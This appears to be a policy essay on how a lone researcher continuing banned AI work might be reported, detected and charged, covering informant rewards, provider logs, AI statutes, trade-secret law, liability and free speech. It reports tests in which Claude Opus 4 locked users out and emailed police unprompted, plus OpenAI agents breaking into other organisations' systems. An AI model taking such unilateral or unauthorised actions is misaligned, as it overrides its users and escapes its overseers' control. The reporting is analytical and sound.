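A useful reporting office would have to accept anonymous reports from anyone, not just employees, and have engineers who could judge them. It would also need a way to dismiss mistaken reports without searching anyone's home. Suppose ten of 10,000 capable people continue banned work, and each has two confidants who each have a 10% chance of reporting them. About two of the ten would be reported. If 1% of the other 9,990 people were also reported, because of a misunderstanding or a grudge, the office would have about 100 innocent suspects and two guilty ones.

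### Whether a reward would help

Scher takes the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards as a model. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties in a case, but only when those penalties exceed $1 million. He Jiankui's fine was about $430,000. At the SEC's rates, an informant would have received $43,000 to $129,000, a substantial sum for most people, but the fine was too small to qualify for a reward.

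A fixed reward from public funds avoids this problem. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers up to $10 million for information about foreign-backed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not the attackers have any money. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. That could matter to an engineer in a state's secret project, but much less to a lone researcher's neighbour.

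If a reward doubled each confidant's chance of reporting (q) from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one report from two confidants would rise from 19% to 36%. However, a researcher who knew about the reward might confide in only one person, and the chance of a report would then be 20%. The reward might still slow the work, because the researcher would have one less person to ask for advice. It would also attract more mistaken reports, so it would make sense to pay only after investigators had confirmed the violation.

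A cash reward would probably influence a landlord or a distant former colleague more than a spouse. A promise of leniency may be more persuasive to close friends, who may report sooner if they expect the researcher to get a warning and lose some chips rather than go to prison.

### Records on a provider's servers

AI agents can replace human helpers who might have reported the researcher. But when an agent runs on a company's servers, the company receives the researcher's instructions and the files the agent reads, and usually keeps them for a time unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

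After its own agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI showed how much a provider can reconstruct. By early October 2026 it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and AI systems were searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. But a search for banned research would lack the known incident that OpenAI started from, and many ordinary programmers also ask agents to train small models. Records held elsewhere may also be lost. Information Age reports that when Asymmetric Security separately analysed how OpenAI agents got into a web portal of Australia's Medicare system, and related activity, some evidence was unavailable because the agents had used disposable email accounts that expired after 48 hours.

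AI providers have said most about reporting violence and hacking. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said human reviewers examine conversations where a user appears to be planning to harm others, and may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 targets, banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities.

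A provider can also notice something suspicious and decide not to report it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. Staff had considered telling the police but concluded that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan. Private AI research would look far less alarming, so a provider would be unlikely to report it unless a law specified what to look for and whom to notify.

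### Whether a model would report its user

An AI model might also report a user on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a computer's command line, was told to act boldly, and encountered serious wrongdoing. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the police and the press. In one test it found apparent fraud in a drug trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

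*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several models on staged misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complicated task lowered it. A lone researcher's agents would usually be working on complicated tasks, and nobody would have told them to watch for violations.

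The scenarios also contained much clearer evidence than a training script would. To recognise banned research, a model would need information about the shutdown, which might have happened after its training ended, and about whether the user had permission. It could easily accuse a student or a licensed laboratory by mistake. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic told the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because it did not consider the model's judgement good enough. Mistakes would do less damage if the model instead refused the work or flagged it to a human reviewer at the provider.

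None of this applies to an open-weight model running at home. No company receives the researcher's instructions, and the researcher can disconnect the computer from the internet or retrain a model that refuses to help. However, the researcher would have to use a somewhat weaker model.

Suppose a researcher has two confidants, each with a 10% chance of reporting the work, and uses a provider with a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 35%. Moving the agents to a computer at home cuts it to 19%. If the researcher then tells nobody, only an outsider such as a landlord or an electrician could notice.

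## What a lone AI researcher could be charged with

A report to the police can lead to charges only if the researcher has broken a law. He Jiankui went to prison for practising medicine illegally, and a jury convicted Zhu of fraud over medical tests. In both cases, prosecutors used laws written for other purposes. An AI researcher working at home has no patients or customers, so prosecutors have fewer charges to choose from.

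Suppose a company in California cancels a project on cheaper training methods because its executives think the results are too dangerous. An engineer on the project resigns, buys eight H100s and continues the work at home. The engineer has copied no files but remembers which methods the team tried and which worked. The engineer tests improvements on an open-weight model that anyone can download. No government has ordered the work to stop.

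### Laws about AI

California's SB 53 applies to people who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An individual could qualify, but eight H100s would need about 400 years to reach that threshold. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting from a published model probably wouldn't bring a researcher closer to the compute threshold, because the definition depends on how much compute the developer has used or intends to use.

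New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to companies that meet both thresholds, so it would not cover the engineer either.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone puts it on the market or into service. The engineer could lose that exemption by releasing the altered model in Europe. Even then, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than six years.

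The engineer could train a model from scratch to the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model, 10²³ FLOP, in about five months. If the engineer put it on the market, they would have duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. But the Act counts a release only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who gives the model away. Regulators enforce all three laws with fines, and none of them would have required the engineer to stop.

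### What the engineer took from the employer

Older laws matter more here, and how they apply depends on what the engineer took from the company.

| Area of law | Took only general skill | Remembers secret methods | Copied files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Probably no breach | Breach of confidentiality | Breach of confidentiality |
| Trade secrets | No claim | Civil claim; a prosecution would be difficult | Civil claim; up to ten years in prison |
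| Computer misuse | No offence | No offence | An offence if the engineer had no right to open the files |
| Export control | Only if something controlled goes abroad or to a foreign national | The same | The same |

The company's best contract claim would be that the engineer is using confidential methods. It could not simply forbid the engineer to work on AI, because California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Damages might be small, since the company had abandoned the project and lost no sales. An injunction would be more useful, because a judge can fine or jail someone who defies it. An engineer who still worked for the company could also lose the invention, because California lets employers claim inventions that employees make in their own time if the work relates to the employer's business.

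A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Knowledge of which experiments failed can qualify, because it saves a competitor from repeating them. Memorising the information instead of copying it is not a reliable defence. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that insurance agents who had memorised a confidential client list should be treated as if they had taken it on paper.

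To convict someone under the general federal offence of trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An engineer who works out of curiosity and sells nothing might not meet the first condition. Prosecutors would also have to distinguish the company's secrets from the skills any experienced engineer has, without a copied file as evidence.

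In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years in prison for each count. The evidence against Ding was much stronger than in the hypothetical, where the engineer has no foreign partner and has left no record of an upload.

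Computer misuse law would add little to the possible charges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to look up the information he misused. An engineer who read the project's code while working on it would therefore not have broken that law either, but logging in with an old password after resigning could be a crime.

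Export control violations carry heavier penalties, up to 20 years in prison if wilful, but running chips at home in California is not an export. The engineer could break the rules by sending the chips to China, or by giving controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. The rules generally exclude technology that is already public, including a published model's weights.

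If the engineer took nothing from the employer except general skill, almost none of these charges would apply. Federal trade-secret law expressly permits people to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering. Under the laws described here, the engineer could lawfully continue research that the company considered too dangerous to finish.

### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Unlike SB 53, it is written to cover individuals. The sponsors' early outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes penalties for "any person or entity" that tries to violate or get around the bill's prohibitions. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what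 the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill has three main restrictions, and each would treat the engineer differently. The first permanently bans superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier outline also covered systems that only "match" human performance. An altered open-weight model on eight chips would be very unlikely to meet the final definition.

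The second restriction is an immediate pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Eight H100s would take about 40 years to perform that many operations, and training gpt-oss-120B took only half as many. The engineer could fall under the pause from the first day by starting with a published model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if training someone else's model further counts as developing an advanced system.

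The third restriction is the most likely to apply. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the bill. The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

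Reason magazine points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research "to build smarter AI". If a court agreed and the downloaded model was good enough, the engineer would be breaking the law before running any experiments. A friend who paid for the chips might be breaking it too, because the ban also covers funding. A defence lawyer could cite Epoch AI's experiment, in which two leading models failed to invent a good training method by themselves. But the prosecution would only need to show that the model greatly accelerates research, and an agent that writes and runs a skilled person's experiments arguably does.

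So the bill could cover the hypothetical before any dangerous system exists, but the offense would be having a file that thousands of other people also have. What sets this engineer apart is the new training method, which is an idea and some code and might not count as a "system". A small model trained to test the method might show none of the six characteristics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closer to the real concern by restricting the research itself, but leaves the punishment to national law.

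The bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. An engineer who sincerely thinks critics have exaggerated the danger might not be reckless about creating a superintelligence. That belief would help less against a charge of possessing a model with a precursor characteristic, since the engineer presumably chose the model because it was good at research.

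A court might refuse to enforce the broadest part of the definition, because the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence. The listed characteristics are more specific, but someone who downloads a model still has to guess how much acceleration is "great". S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, instead defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. That threshold is clearer, but it would miss anything the engineer could train at home.

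The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Several employees of AI companies supported it, but in September Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. President Trump opposes such controls. The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, told Roll Call that the group wanted "a more measured approach".

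The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Casar has suggested that the next one pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses the term once without defining it, so the drafters of the new bill would have to decide whether it covers a person who uses an AI agent to test training methods. A British bill against superintelligence is also unlikely to pass, because it is a private member's bill and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*.

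### Why the threat of damages would not work

If the engineer's work hurt people, the victims could sue for damages even without an AI statute. In principle, the prospect of paying should make the engineer careful. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay, takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity.

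Suppose the engineer owns $400,000 and the project has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million. But the engineer can't lose more than $400,000 in court, so the expected cost to the engineer is:

0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000

A $20,000 precaution that removes the risk would be well worth the money to society. But the engineer would be $16,000 worse off by taking it, and would need at least $2 million in assets before it was worthwhile for them. Even these figures overstate the threat of liability, because they assume that victims can trace the harm to the engineer.

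The type of liability makes some difference. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $3,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, the precaution saves the engineer only half of the expected $4,000, so the engineer skips it. Under a negligence rule, people who take reasonable care pay nothing, so the precaution saves the full $4,000 and is worth buying. Shavell found that negligence generally has this advantage, but loses it when precautions are expensive. The engineer would not spend $20,000 under either rule.

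In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI developer causes a smaller accident that could have turned into a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of a $100,000 accident and a 0.01% chance of a $10 billion disaster after which nobody could collect damages. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for the small accident, because the accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

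American courts would have trouble awarding the $100 million in punitive damages in this example on top of $100,000 in compensation. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. This award would be 1,000 times the compensation. A legislature could remove some of the obstacles, and the threat might then influence a company with billions of dollars. It would have much less effect on the engineer, who can't lose more than $400,000. At a 1% chance of having to pay, the punitive damages would raise the engineer's expected cost only from $1,000 to $4,000.

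Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer with enough money to pay for a large accident would want to know what the developer was doing, and could charge more for dangerous work or refuse to cover it. This makes sense for a company that applies for a policy, but a person working in secret would not apply. A government could instead require cloud providers to insure against harm caused by their customers, which would give the providers a reason to ask questions that American rules don't yet require. The requirement would not apply to chips that the engineer already owns.

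Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, which is one of the standard economic arguments for having criminal law as well as lawsuits. But a long sentence does little to deter an engineer who doesn't expect to be caught.

### Free speech

If Congress made the research a crime, the engineer could argue that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order that blocks publication in advance.

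The government did obtain such an order in 1979, when a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret no matter who produces it, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. Judge Robert Warren agreed, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

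That September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. The case showed that one judge would block a technical article when the possible harm was great enough and a statute supported the order, but no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The case also showed that an order against one publisher achieves little when other people can work out the same facts, as they usually can with training methods.

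The encryption cases of the 1990s concerned computer code, so they are closer to AI research. American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon and counted posting it on the internet as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California decided that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech, and that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

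Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting ruling. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that national security could justify some restrictions. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the new export rules were lawful. A year later, a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because of what the program did.

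These rulings give some protection to an engineer who publishes readable code. They do not settle whether a model's weights are speech, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything, and they do not establish a right to run an experiment. A law against training models above a certain size would regulate what people do with machines, so courts would probably treat it more like the DVD order than like a ban on a magazine article. The engineer's private notes and conversations would have much stronger protection.

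A paper describing the new method would also be hard to ban, even though someone with a large cluster could use it to apply the method. Congress could try to punish publication instead of blocking it. To survive in court, such a law might need to require proof that the engineer knowingly helped someone commit a crime, as the law on bomb-making instructions does. An engineer who sincerely believed the method was safe would then probably be acquitted.
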